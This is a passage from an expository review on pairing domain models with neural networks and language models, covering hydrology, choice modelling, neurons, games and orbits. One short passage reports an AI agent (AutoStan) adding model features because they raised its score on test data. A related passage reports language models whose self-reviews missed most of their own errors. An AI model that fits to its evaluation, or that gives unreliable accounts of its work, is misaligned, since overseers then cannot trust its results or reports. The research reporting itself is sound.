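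This works only if delivery costs are unrelated to income. If they are related, the analyst can first subtract the average delivery cost at each income level. Andrews, Barahona and colleagues call the general condition strong exclusion. They knew of no published estimates of demand for competing products that met it.

A simulation of sales of 39 beers compared the method with strong exclusion to a standard method. When the model was wrong only about how much customers liked each beer in general, the strong-exclusion method estimated the response to price almost without bias, while the standard method became severely biased. When the model was also wrong about how customers switch between beers as prices change, the strong-exclusion method worked well only if that error was small. At the largest error tested, both methods did badly and the strong-exclusion method was slightly worse. It also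 discards some of the variation in the data, so its estimates are less precise, and the standard method is more accurate when the model is nearly right.

Strong exclusion would not have rescued the toll forecast, because the mistake there was about the effect of the toll itself.

*Minimizing sensitivity to model misspecification* (Bonhomme and Weidner, 2022) presents a method that chooses the estimate with the smallest worst-case error across all processes close to the model, and widens the confidence intervals to match. The method requires the model to be nearly right, and someone has to decide how large a model error to allow for.

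### Pulling a flexible model towards theory

An analyst who doubts the domain model but does not want to discard it can use it as a guide. Mao and Zheng (2020), in *Structural Regularization*, propose a way to do this:

1. Fit the domain model to part of the data.
2. Use it to generate artificial data, including data for the new conditions if the analyst knows what they will be.
3. Fit a flexible model, such as a polynomial, to the artificial data.
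4. Refit the flexible model to the rest of the real data, with a penalty for moving its coefficients away from their values in step 3.

The size of the penalty, λ, controls how strongly theory influences the result. In the simplest case, each coefficient is a weighted average, (data value + λ × theory value) / (1 + λ). If the data give a slope of 1 and the theory gives 3, the result is 2 when λ = 1 and 2.5 when λ = 3. Mao and Zheng choose λ by testing on held-out data, preferably the data closest to the new conditions.

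They tried the method on three kinds of simulated data:

- *Auctions.* The models learned from auctions with 5 to 30 bidders and predicted the winning bid with up to 50. The domain model assumed rational bidders and a particular distribution of what the item was worth to them.
- *Market entry.* The models learned from the first 250 periods and predicted how many firms would operate in the next 250, when profits were higher. The domain model assumed that firms foresaw future profits.
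- *Demand.* The models estimated how sales depend on a monopolist's price, with no new conditions. The domain model assumed that the monopolist set the most profitable price.

The table shows the average squared errors, using the new conditions for auctions and market entry. Only errors in the same setting are comparable.

| Setting | What was misspecified | Statistical model | Domain model | Combination |
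|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions | Nothing in the domain model | 118.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Auctions | Distribution of bidders' values | 595.4 | 160.6 | 12.9 |
| Auctions | Bidders' rationality | 18.6 | 98.1 | 817.8 |
| Market entry | Nothing in the domain model | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| Market entry | Firms expected profits to stay the same | 0.737 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| Market entry | Firms ignored the future | 0.058 | 0.099 | 0.109 |
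| Demand | Nothing in either model | 7.8 | 0.9 | 13.4 |
| Demand | Domain model | 5.3 | 203.9 | 11.5 |
| Demand | Statistical model | 2,601.9 | 1.0 | 15.2 |
| Demand | Both models | 423.4 | 203.9 | 12.6 |

Mao and Zheng's figures show that when the bidders in their auction experiments were not rational, the combination had by far the largest error. This contradicts their statement that in all the auction experiments, the combination did much better in new conditions than the statistical model and any misspecified domain model. Its average bias was the lowest, so the error came from predictions that varied enormously from one simulated dataset to the next. This may have happened because the combination was a fifth-degree polynomial, which can swing wildly outside the range of its data if the penalty is too weak.

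Across the ten experiments, the combination had the lowest error in three and the highest in three. Its best results were for demand, where it was never as accurate as a correct model but avoided the very large errors that each of the other two made when wrong.

A basic limit of the method is that the analyst has to choose λ using data from the old conditions. In the toll example, data from before the toll contain no information about refunds, so they cannot show how far to trust the logit's forecast.

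The combination also largely loses the structural interpretation that an overseer wanted from a domain model. Mao and Zheng acknowledge this loss, and that it prevents analysts from using the combination to calculate how much a policy benefits people. If a polynomial has been pulled towards a logit, for example, none of its coefficients is a value of time. If a neural network supplies the logit's coefficients, they keep their familiar names, but the network's adjustments to them can mask errors in the logit.

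### Why passing tests is not enough

Physicists have long dealt with models that fit well and turn out to be wrong, and *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro et al., 2026) reviews how they do so now that machine learning is part of many analyses. The paper counts a model as correctly specified only if both its causal structure and its predictions are right. Tests on data can check only the predictions, so a model can pass every test and still have the wrong mechanism. The paper concludes that no diagnostic can confirm that a model is correct.

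A failed test does not show what is wrong. In 2011 the OPERA experiment recorded neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light because its timing equipment was faulty. In 1998 two groups of astronomers expected to find that cosmic expansion was slowing down, but their data showed it accelerating. Physicists checked for dust, calibration errors and biased samples before accepting that their model of the universe was wrong.

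Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend running many different tests, correcting the model and testing again. They think machine learning makes the problem both worse and easier to find. A network trained on simulations inherits the simulator's errors, but it can also detect mismatches in data with too many dimensions for a person to inspect.

Known approximations can also mislead. Astronomers often estimate a galaxy's distance from its colour, using a smaller sample of galaxies whose distances they know precisely. If that sample contains too many bright, nearby galaxies, the estimates for the others will be biased, and the stated uncertainty may be too. An overseer who checks a parameter against published measurements runs the same risk if those measurements come from unrepresentative people or places.

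### When to impose structure

A domain model helps least when the data already cover the conditions of interest, as in the gamble and hospital examples, because wrong assumptions then only add error. In Mao and Zheng's demand experiments, assuming the wrong pricing behaviour raised the error from about 5 to about 204, although the analyst had enough information to estimate demand without that assumption.

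Any prediction outside the data rests on an assumption, even if it is only that nothing will change. A domain model is more promising there if its parameters stay about the same when the analyst fits it to different parts of the data. In the y = x² example, fitting separate lines to the inputs below and above 0.5 gives slopes of 0.5 and 1.5. The difference would have given the analyst a reason not to extend the line to 2, even though it fitted well overall. This test is less useful when the model is wrong about something that appears nowhere in the data, such as a refund.

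A wrong model is still closer to the truth than a forecast of no change if it gets the direction right and predicts less than twice the effect's true size. It can understate the effect by any amount and still be an improvement.

In the pension bonus case that Lumsdaine and colleagues studied, the model's advantage over assuming no change varied by age. Assuming no change meant predicting that departure rates would stay at their 1981 levels, from before the bonus. The structural model was much closer to the actual rates at ages 60 and 62. At 58 it was only slightly better, predicting a rise of 26 points when the actual rise was 14. At 55 the bonus seems to have had almost no effect, and the model was worse than assuming no change.

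The model was also worse at 65, which was partly foreseeable because it had already predicted far too few departures at that age in 1980. It predicted a rate about 10 points higher for 1982 than for 1980. Adding those 10 points to the actual 1981 rate gives 70%, which is closer to the true 90% than either the model's forecast or the forecast of no change.

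## How is a neural network made to answer in model parameters?

Most of the domain models so far had a few parameters, which an analyst estimated once for a whole group of people. A neural network can supply different values for each person or place, so a simple set of equations can fit much more varied data. Some of the most closely studied systems of this kind predict how much water a river will carry each day.

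### A river basin as a set of stores

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022) built the system in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs* around HBV, a simple water-balance model. HBV treats a river basin as connected stores of water, such as snow, soil and two underground layers. Each day it adds rain, subtracts evaporation and moves water between the stores and into the river, without creating or losing any.

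A slow underground store follows a rule like this:

- release = storage / k
- storage tomorrow = storage today + inflow − release

The parameter k, in days, describes how slowly the ground drains. Suppose the store holds 100 mm of water, averaged over the basin, and 1 mm seeps in that day. If k = 50, the store releases 2 mm and holds 99 mm the next day. In a basin of 500 square kilometres, that release adds about 12 cubic metres a second to the river. If k = 20, the store releases 5 mm and empties sooner.

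If no more water arrives, the release drops to about 1.1 mm a day after 30 days for both values of k. A single measurement on that day could not identify k, but a record of the whole month could.

### From weather to parameters

The system has two steps:

- θ = LSTM(x, A)
- q = HBV(θ, x)

Here x is the weather, A is a list of 35 fixed facts about the basin, such as its slope and soil, θ is the list of HBV's parameters, and q is the river's flow. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that reads the weather one day at a time and carries information forward from earlier days. Rain is an input to both the LSTM and HBV. The LSTM uses it only to choose parameters, while HBV's water balance has to include all of it.

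A network's raw outputs can be any number, including a negative drainage time. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, prevent this in a close relative of HBV by giving each of its eight parameters a range. For the slowest store, k has to be between 10 and 1,000 days, so they convert the raw output o using

k = 10 + 990 / (1 + exp(−o))

An output of −3.17 sets k to 50 days, and an output of 0 sets it to 505 days. Without ranges, the network could not find parameters that made the water model work. But no output can take k outside its range, so an overseer learns nothing by checking that k is within it.

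### Training without correct answers

Nobody has measured the true k for most basins, so the network cannot learn from examples of correct parameters. It learns from errors in the predicted flow, which requires calculating how each parameter contributed to those errors.

Suppose the store holds 100 mm and k is 50 days, so the system predicts a flow of 2 mm, but the gauge shows 3 mm. Raising k by a day would reduce the predicted flow by about 100/50² = 0.04 mm and increase the squared error by about 0.08, so k should be lower. The chain rule uses the effect of k on the error to calculate the effect of the network's raw output, and then of each weight. Training then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

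k also affects how much water stays in the store, and so the flow for weeks afterwards. Automatic differentiation software tracks all these effects, but only if someone has written the water model in a suitable form. Feng and colleagues wrote HBV in PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks. *From calibration to parameter learning* (2020), which proposed this approach and called it differentiable parameter learning, notes that rewriting older models takes a lot of expert labour. The alternative is to change each weight a little and rerun the model, which would take far too long for a large network.

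Hydrologists traditionally fitted a model to each river separately. Feng and colleagues trained one network on 671 American basins at once, so an error in one basin changes the weights that produce parameters for all of them. The network can then estimate parameters for a river with no gauge from its weather and facts about its basin. *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (Ji, Song and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a global model, using 4,746 basins for training and testing.

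The parameters also depend on how the designer scores errors. Feng and colleagues gave three quarters of the weight to ordinary errors in flow and one quarter to errors on a logarithmic scale, to make dry periods count for more. Because HBV only approximates a real basin, a different weighting would probably have produced different parameters.

### Constant and daily parameters

HBV's parameters were originally constant for each basin. Feng and colleagues also let the network choose new values for one or two of them every day. One was β, which controls how much rain runs off:

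runoff = rain × (soil water / soil capacity)^β

If 20 mm of rain falls on soil that is half full, 10 mm runs off when β = 1, 5 mm when β = 2 and 1.25 mm when β = 4. The network's values for β were highest in October and lowest in March or April, so the same rain on equally wet soil produced more runoff in spring. Feng and colleagues suggest that this seasonal change made up for a gap in HBV, where water stored deep underground has no effect on surface runoff. If so, β no longer described only the soil, and such parameters may not keep their meaning.

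Hydrologists usually score these models by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, on which 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. These are the median scores across the basins, for years that Feng and colleagues did not use in training:

| System | Median score |
|---|---|
| Original HBV, constant parameters from a network | 0.628 |
| Modified HBV, constant parameters | 0.694 |
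| Modified HBV, two daily parameters | 0.715 |
| LSTM predicting flow directly | 0.72 |

Daily parameters therefore closed most of the remaining gap to the LSTM. Feng and colleagues warn against using many of them, because the system could effectively become an ordinary LSTM. They also think some parameters, such as those for groundwater drainage, should never change from day to day.

The modified system that achieved the larger gain, from 0.628 to 0.694, averages sixteen copies of HBV. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, attributes most of the improvement to this mixture. An overseer who asked for a basin's drainage time would get sixteen answers, and their average would not describe how the basin behaves. For example, two stores of 100 mm with k = 20 and k = 100 initially release 3 mm on average, the same as a single 100 mm store with k = 33. After 30 days without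 rain, the pair releases 0.9 mm on average, while the single store releases 1.2 mm.

In all these systems the designer fixes the stores, the equations, the parameter ranges and which parameters may change daily. Training determines how weather and geography translate into parameters. An overseer can see the parameters and also the estimated soil water, evaporation and groundwater flow, which an LSTM trained only on river flow does not provide.

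The fixed equations can also make predictions worse. In the British study by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, the hybrid model had a median score of 0.84 and the LSTM 0.87, but the hybrid scored below zero in 44 of 669 basins, compared with 3 for the LSTM. Faulty weather data probably explain many of these failures. If the rainfall record is too low, a model that conserves water cannot make up the shortfall, whereas an LSTM can learn to predict more water than was recorded.

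### Learning from simulated data

A network can learn from correct parameters if a domain model generates the training data. Wei and Jiang (2024), in *Estimating Parameters of Structural Models Using Neural Networks*, do this as follows:

1. Choose a domain model and a plausible range for its parameters.
2. Pick parameter values at random from the range and simulate a dataset.
3. Summarize the dataset in a few statistics, such as averages and correlations.
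4. Repeat many times, and train a network to recover the parameters from the statistics.
5. Give the network the same statistics from the real data.

Unlike the river network, this one produces a single set of parameters for a whole dataset, and the domain model then makes forecasts on its own. The designer chooses the domain model, the range and the statistics, and the network learns only how to estimate the parameters. An overseer sees the estimates and a measure of their uncertainty.

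With enough simulations, the estimate approaches the average of all the parameter values that could have produced the statistics, weighted by how likely each is. In the commuter example where everyone faced the same two options, coefficients of −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per dollar fitted the data exactly as well as −0.05 and −0.125. If these two pairs were the only candidates and equally likely, the network would output their average, −0.075 and −0.3125. That average implies a value of time of $14.40 an hour, when the true value is either $12 or $24. The reported uncertainty would be large, at 0.025 for the time coefficient and 0.1875 for the cost coefficient, so the overseer could tell that the data had not determined which pair was correct.

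The network inherits errors in the domain model from the simulations, and the uncertainty does not cover them. Wei and Jiang tested a milder problem, in which the true value lay outside the training range. Most estimates fell between that range and the true value.

The method is most useful when estimating a model the usual way requires a lot of simulation. Wei and Jiang applied it to a model of how shoppers search for products online, where the number of possible search paths is enormous. In simulated tests, it was more accurate than the standard method with the same amount of computation. The method would offer little for a plain logit model, because analysts can write down the probability of each choice directly.

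### Parameters for each person

Farrell and colleagues also applied the river design to borrowers in their loan study. The network estimates how sensitive each borrower is to the interest rate, so the lender can calculate the most profitable rate for each type of customer.

The commuter example shows what individual parameters add. Suppose a network gives a student coefficients of −0.05 per minute and −0.5 per dollar, and a surgeon −0.2 and −0.25. Their values of time are $6 and $48 an hour. The logit then predicts the chance that each will drive:

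| Commuter | No toll | $3 toll |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 44% | 15% |
| Surgeon | 92% | 85% |

An overseer can see not only that fewer people would drive, but also whom the toll would affect most and why.

Farrell and colleagues prove that fixing how price affects choice reduces the data needed, because the network has to learn only how tastes vary. However, times and costs must then vary among people of each type, not just across the whole dataset.

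"Individual" parameters actually describe types of people. *Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models* (2024) notes that the design leaves out differences between people that the data do not record. Two surgeons with the same recorded characteristics get the same coefficients, even if only one of them dislikes trains. Farrell and colleagues show how to calculate standard errors for averages across people, such as expected profit, but those standard errors do not show whether the coefficients are right for any one person.

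### Language models that fit or write the model

A language model can give a structured answer without using a domain model. In *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested two systems that return a probability for each option on a list. The systems predicted Swiss travel choices less accurately than standard choice models. Their answers contained no coefficient for time or cost, so an overseer would have had only the probabilities to check.

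A language model can also set the parameters of an existing domain model, which is closer to the river design. *HydroAgent* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with CREST, which the US National Weather Service uses to forecast flash floods. CREST is not differentiable, so the training method described above would not work with it. Instead, the language model proposes values for 13 parameters, runs CREST, compares the result with the river gauge readings and tries again.

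Li and colleagues tested nine language models that were current in April 2026. At the main test gauge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.754 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.749, while a human expert using a statistical search program scored 0.85. Only Opus 4.7 matched the expert at any gauge, and it did so at one of the four. Several models stopped after one or two of the 20 rounds allowed, and weaker ones kept proposing impossible values.

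Even the best models sometimes diagnosed an error correctly and then changed the wrong parameter. For instance, a model would identify that the river fell at the wrong rate after a flood, but adjust how water moves along the channel instead of how it drains from the soil. An overseer who read only the explanation would miss this, but could see it in the record of parameter changes.

Language models can also supply the data. In *Agentic Economic Modeling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models answer a survey about delivery options in place of customers, then fitted a logit model to their choices. The resulting coefficients were slightly less accurate than those estimated from a small sample of real customers. When the researchers first used the real customers' answers to correct the language models' answers, the coefficients became more accurate than those from the small sample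 alone. An overseer would need to ask whose choices such a coefficient describes before relying on it.

In other work, the language model chooses the equations as well. Sfeir, Nova and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist choice modelling?*, asked twelve versions of leading language models to design logit models. Several proposed sensible formulas, but only OpenAI's o3, which could run its own code, correctly estimated the parameters. Estimation was less of an obstacle in *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026), where an AI agent that could run code estimated its chosen model successfully in all 25 attempts on real demand data.

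In *AutoStan*, Dürr (2026) gave an agent, Claude Code, still more freedom. It wrote models in Stan, a language for statistical models, and kept or undid each change according to how well the model predicted hidden test data. Dürr supplied the data, the scoring program and about 56 lines of general instructions. In one test, the agent began with a straight line and ended with a wave-shaped curve, noise that varied along the curve and a separate term for outliers. It estimated that about 6% of the observations were outliers, close to the true share. Its predictions were slightly better than those of TabPFN, a strong general-purpose network that doesn't describe the curve, noise or outliers in this way.

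An overseer can read every assumption in a Stan file, but the file may not show why the agent made them. When the outlier model proved unstable, the agent fixed the spread of the outliers at 10 after looking at the data. In another test, the true process had straight lines, but the agent added bends because they happened to improve the score on the test data, and a reader could easily mistake those bends for a discovery.

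Other researchers have tried to make this kind of search more reliable. Statistical models taken straight from a language model are often flawed, so *RefineStat* (2025) rewrites parts of a model when standard diagnostics show problems. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) keeps many candidate models and weights them by how well they explain the data. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses an AI system to write short programs that imitate how people and language models play a repeated game. It treats the programs as hypotheses about behaviour and examines the simplest ones that fit well rather than the ones that fit best.

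Xia combined an AI-assisted search for equations with a network that supplies parameters. AI agents helped improve a river model with 11 parameters per basin. Every version had to obey certain rules, such as conserving water, and each change started from a specific error and an explanation in the scientific literature. For example, the model predicted too much water during low flows in dry regions, where real rivers lose water through their beds. Xia added a loss of L × (1 − exp(−flow/L)), where L is the average amount the bed can absorb. If L is 1 mm a day, the river loses 91% of a 0.2 mm flow but only 20% of a 5 mm flow.

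In the final model, a network sets 35 parameters for each basin once, from facts about the basin, and they do not change with the weather. In years held out from training, the model's median score was 0.863 in Britain and 0.765 in the United States, compared with 0.869 and 0.751 for an LSTM. An average of several LSTMs did slightly better than an average of several versions of Xia's model.

This gives an overseer one constant value for each parameter and a stated reason for each equation. But Xia generally kept a change only if it made predictions more accurate, so the model's accuracy is not independent evidence that the reasons are correct.

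## Do networks tied to a domain model cope better with new conditions?

Fixed equations usually make a hybrid model slightly less accurate on rivers and weather like those in its training data. They could still be worth using if they make the model more reliable under new conditions. Researchers have tested hybrids on unusually large floods and on neurons receiving unfamiliar stimuli, and have tested language models with theory-based instructions on new games. Others have asked whether a network without fixed equations learns the underlying structure anyway, in which case nobody would need to impose it.

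### Larger floods

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues followed up their British study with *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation to extreme events* (2025), which compares a hybrid with an LSTM and traditional water models. The hybrid and the LSTM performed about equally well in most cases, but in the most extreme cases the hybrid had slightly lower errors and could produce higher peak flows.

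This may be because an LSTM's equations limit how much flow it can predict. Its prediction is typically a weighted sum of internal values that always lie between −1 and 1, plus a constant. With three such values, weights of 10, 6 and 4 mm, and a constant of 1 mm, the LSTM cannot predict more than 21 mm of flow a day, however hard it rains. A real LSTM has many more internal values, but its trained weights still set a ceiling. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that the predictions of simpler networks made of similar bounded units level off to a constant as the inputs move away from the training range.

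In HBV, the flow out of a store is proportional to the water in it, so the flow has no such ceiling. A network still sets the drainage time k, and it might set it badly in a storm unlike any in its training data, but the permitted range for k limits the resulting error.

A larger flood changes the inputs but may leave the basin mostly unchanged. A warmer climate could also change how the basin works, for example if plants take up more water, and parameters learned in the old climate would then be wrong. The flood results are therefore weak evidence about forecasts for a warmer climate.

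### Biased rainfall records

As the British study suggested, fixed equations can also lower accuracy when the rainfall records are wrong. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* tests this with networks that have to conserve water, so that rainfall, flow and losses add up. This constraint did seem to reduce accuracy, and networks without it learned to correct for errors in the records that varied by place and time. But it explained only a small part of the accuracy gap between deep learning and traditional models. A developer who dropped the constraint would lose a property that an overseer can easily understand, and would probably gain little accuracy.

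A free network can learn to correct for faulty data, but that correction can fail when conditions change. Suppose 100 mm of rain falls in a month, 40 mm evaporates and 60 mm reaches the river, but a faulty gauge records only 80 mm of rain. A model that conserves water and has the right evaporation predicts a flow of 80 − 40 = 40 mm, which is too low. A free network can learn the rule 1.25 × recorded rain − 40, which gives the correct 60 mm. If the weather service then repairs the gauge, the gauge records 100 mm in a similar month. The free network predicts 1.25 × 100 − 40 = 85 mm, while the water-conserving model predicts the correct flow of 100 − 40 = 60 mm.

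### A neuron with a missing part

The river hybrids use a network to choose parameters for a complete set of equations. Beck, Deistler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs*, use one to fill a gap in the equations. Their domain model is the standard description of how a neuron's voltage changes as charged particles flow through channels in its membrane. Each channel has gates, and a gate that is open by a fraction x changes at the rate

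(x∞ − x) / τ

where x∞ is the level the gate is heading for and τ is how long it takes to respond. Both depend on the voltage. If x is 0.2, x∞ is 0.8 and τ is 5 milliseconds, the gate starts to open at a rate of 0.12 per millisecond, and after 5 milliseconds at a constant voltage it has reached 0.58.

Beck and colleagues simulated a neuron, removed the equations for its potassium channel and had a network supply x∞ and τ for each voltage. They trained the network on a single voltage recording, made while the neuron received a current of 15 picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere). The completed model also reproduced the neuron's response to currents from 9 to 21 picoamperes, and to a stimulus twice as long as the one used in training.

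This worked because the gates respond to voltage, whatever current produced it. A neuron given 9 or 21 picoamperes passes through many of the same voltages as one given 15, so even with a new stimulus, the learned functions received mostly familiar inputs. At very high and low voltages, which the neuron rarely reached in training, the learned functions differed from the true ones, so a stimulus that held the neuron at such voltages could produce large errors.

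Training was also unreliable. With clean data and correct values for the other parameters, 85% of 20 runs converged. The share fell to 40% with the noisiest recording and to 50% with the largest error in those parameters. The neuron was simulated, so the rest of the equations had the right form. The result shows that a hybrid can generalize to new stimuli when most of the domain model is right, but it doesn't show that a free network would have failed.

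### Choosing how to extrapolate

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, show how much extrapolation depends on choosing the right structure. In one experiment, they compared two laws, x² and the exponential 4^(x−1), which are nearly the same between x = 1 and x = 2. Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and at x = 1.5 they equal 2.25 and 2. At x = 10, x² is 100 and the exponential is 262,144.

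Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noisy data from between 1 and 2 and tested them between 2 and 10. One model was an ordinary neural network. The others were a power law, which is a straight line when both x and y are on logarithmic scales, and an exponential, which is a straight line when only y is. The table shows their average errors beyond the training range, relative to the average size of the true values:

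| Model | Error if the truth is x² | Error if the truth is 4^(x−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 85% | 100% |
| Power law | 3% | 100% |
| Exponential | over 9,999% | 13% |

The right structure made the error far smaller than the network's. When the true function was x², the wrong structure made the error more than a hundred times larger. Within the training range, every model in the table had an error between 1% and about 3%.

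The wrong law did fit slightly worse than the right one, with an error of about 3% compared with 1%, so a careful analyst might have picked correctly. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how reliably the true law can be picked by its fit to the training data. If two laws typically differ by ε over the training range, the noise has a standard deviation of σ and there are n observations, no test on those data can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n × ε / 2σ) of picking the true law, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is 0.02, σ is 0.2 and n is 100, that limit is 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. With 10,000 observations the limit is close to 100%, but other laws always exist that differ from the true one by less than 0.02 over the training range and diverge from it outside that range.

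A few observations from just outside the range can be much more useful than many additional ones from within it. For example, the two laws give different values at x = 3, 9 and 16. For a new toll, this would mean trying it on one road before forecasting its effect on a whole city.

In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues taught models the sine function between −π and π and tested them up to 3π. TabPFN, the general-purpose network that Dürr's agent narrowly beat, had an error of 226% when given x as its input, but only 0.1% when given sin x and cos x instead, with no change to its weights. Sin x and cos x repeat every 2π, so values of x beyond π produce the same inputs as values in the training range. The improvement is less impressive because one of the inputs, sin x, was the answer. But the neuron model also gained from this kind of change, since its gates depend on a quantity that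 stays mostly within its old range when the stimulus changes.

### Economic theory as instructions

A developer can also supply structure in words when predicting human behaviour. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) had the language model GPT-4o play games as people with various ways of thinking, and used its choices to predict what real people would do.

Manning and Horton illustrate the idea with a game in which one person decides how to split $20 with another. Suppose people usually give away between $6 and $9. An instruction to offer a random amount in that range reproduces the data, but makes no sense if there is only $5 to split. An instruction to be "self-interested but fair" could fit the same data and still make sense in the $5 game. Testing on held-back data from the $20 game would not distinguish between the two instructions, so they tested their agents on different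 games.

Their main training data came from a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20. Each player receives the amount they request, plus a bonus if they request exactly one less than the other player. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, someone who expects that asks for 19, and someone who expects 19 asks for 18. The researchers wrote instructions for agents to reason at different depths and found the mixture of agents that best matched a set of fewer than 200 human choices. They then checked the mixture on variants of the game.

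For comparison, they did the same with instructions that had no basis in theory, such as acting like a historical figure, having a certain Myers-Briggs personality type or picking particular numbers. These sometimes matched people's choices in one variant but failed in others. In four new games, the agents based on theory had prediction errors 53% to 73% lower than GPT-4o without special instructions, while the other agents were often no better than it, or worse. Since both kinds of agent had learned from the same human choices, the difference seems to come from the theory.

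For a larger test, Manning and Horton varied the rules to define 883,320 games. Some rewarded cooperation, while in others one player's gain was the other's loss. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people each play one. The agents, which the researchers had built months earlier, were the best predictors of people's first choices. In the average game, they gave the choices people actually made:

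- 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without the instructions
- 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model, a standard theory of limited reasoning
- 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds perfectly to the other

The 1,500 games were a random sample, so the results apply to the other games in the set, within a margin of error. As in the study of gambles by Andrews and colleagues, the results do not extend beyond that set. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might predict people better without instructions, which would shrink the first advantage.

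This structure is looser than the river equations. An overseer can read the instructions and see what share of the agents received each one, and those shares resemble parameters. But GPT-4o, not a formula, turns them into a prediction. It also uses whatever else it has learned about people, which may be why its predictions were better than those of the formal theories.

### Planetary orbits

Developers would not need to supply structure if networks found it in the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with planetary orbits. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton explained them by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. His law also applies to many other problems.

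Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation. They then gave the network some of the true forces and trained it further to report the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had already represented orbits in Newton's terms.

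The transformer's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. The program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a planet's mass. As a check, the researchers also made force predictions with a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities. The program recovered Newton's law from those predictions in all five samples.

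They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always suggested legal moves. When further trained to draw the board, one network often drew a wrong board that allowed the same legal next moves as the true one. It had learned the features of the board that its training task required. That knowledge still helped with another task. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves correctly identified which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had not.

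Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits partly to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the transformer had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, and gravity depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up.

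What the transformer learned then depended on how much of the past it could see. With 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, as Kepler would have described it. With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

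Suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, in units where gravity gives it an acceleration of 1 towards the centre. In one time step of 0.2, it moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Its next horizontal coordinate is 2 × 1 − 0.980 − 0.04 × 1 = 0.980, and its next vertical coordinate is 0 + 0.199 = 0.199. Both are correct to three decimals.

A general-purpose network can therefore learn to represent forces, but this one did so because the researchers limited how many past positions it was given, knowing that Newton's law needs only two. This assumes much less than writing down the law, but it still builds in some physics. Training for accuracy alone would have favoured the other version of the transformer, which received more past positions and made better predictions. Liu and colleagues speculate that the version with forces would do better in truly new situations. Finding a force in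 a network's internal activity does not prove that the network uses it to make predictions.

### Language models in invented worlds

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's path and 10 of the 450 forces along it, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor.

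In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave a harder task to three newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models read everyday descriptions of worlds with different physics, then had to work out the rules, write them in a usable form, make numerical predictions and review their own work. Six of 15 runs passed the first three steps in a world where force equals mass times velocity, and six of 15 passed them in a world that followed Aristotle's physics. None of the 15 runs passed them in a more complex invented world with four sets of phenomena.

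In the complex world, the models almost always got the direction of a change right, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. The simplest world, where force equals mass times velocity, shows how this can happen. A constant push there produces a constant speed, so pushing for twice as long moves an object twice as far. In ordinary physics, an object that starts at rest moves four times as far. The object moves further under both laws, so only the size of the change shows which law a model used.

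An overseer could not have relied on the models to report such errors, because in at least two thirds of the runs that contained one, the model's review found none. These models were current in July 2026, and later ones may do better. This kind of error matters for oversight whichever model makes it, because a forecast can have the right direction and a plausible explanation and still be based on the wrong law.

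### A transformer and the Lucas critique

A similar debate began in economics in December 2025. In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas simulated data from a New Keynesian model, a simple kind of DSGE model, with many different parameter values. They trained a transformer on these data and tested it on an economy whose parameter values were not in the training data.

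Over 50 periods, the transformer's forecasts of output, inflation and interest rates almost matched the simulated economy. Gupta and Imas also tested its predictions of the effects of a single shock, such as a change in policy. It usually got the initial direction right and the size roughly right, but the predicted effects swung up and down too much and sometimes changed sign. A linear regression on past values did worse, with squared errors about ten times as large in the forecasting test. Gupta and Imas concluded that transformers weaken the Lucas critique in practice but do not remove it.

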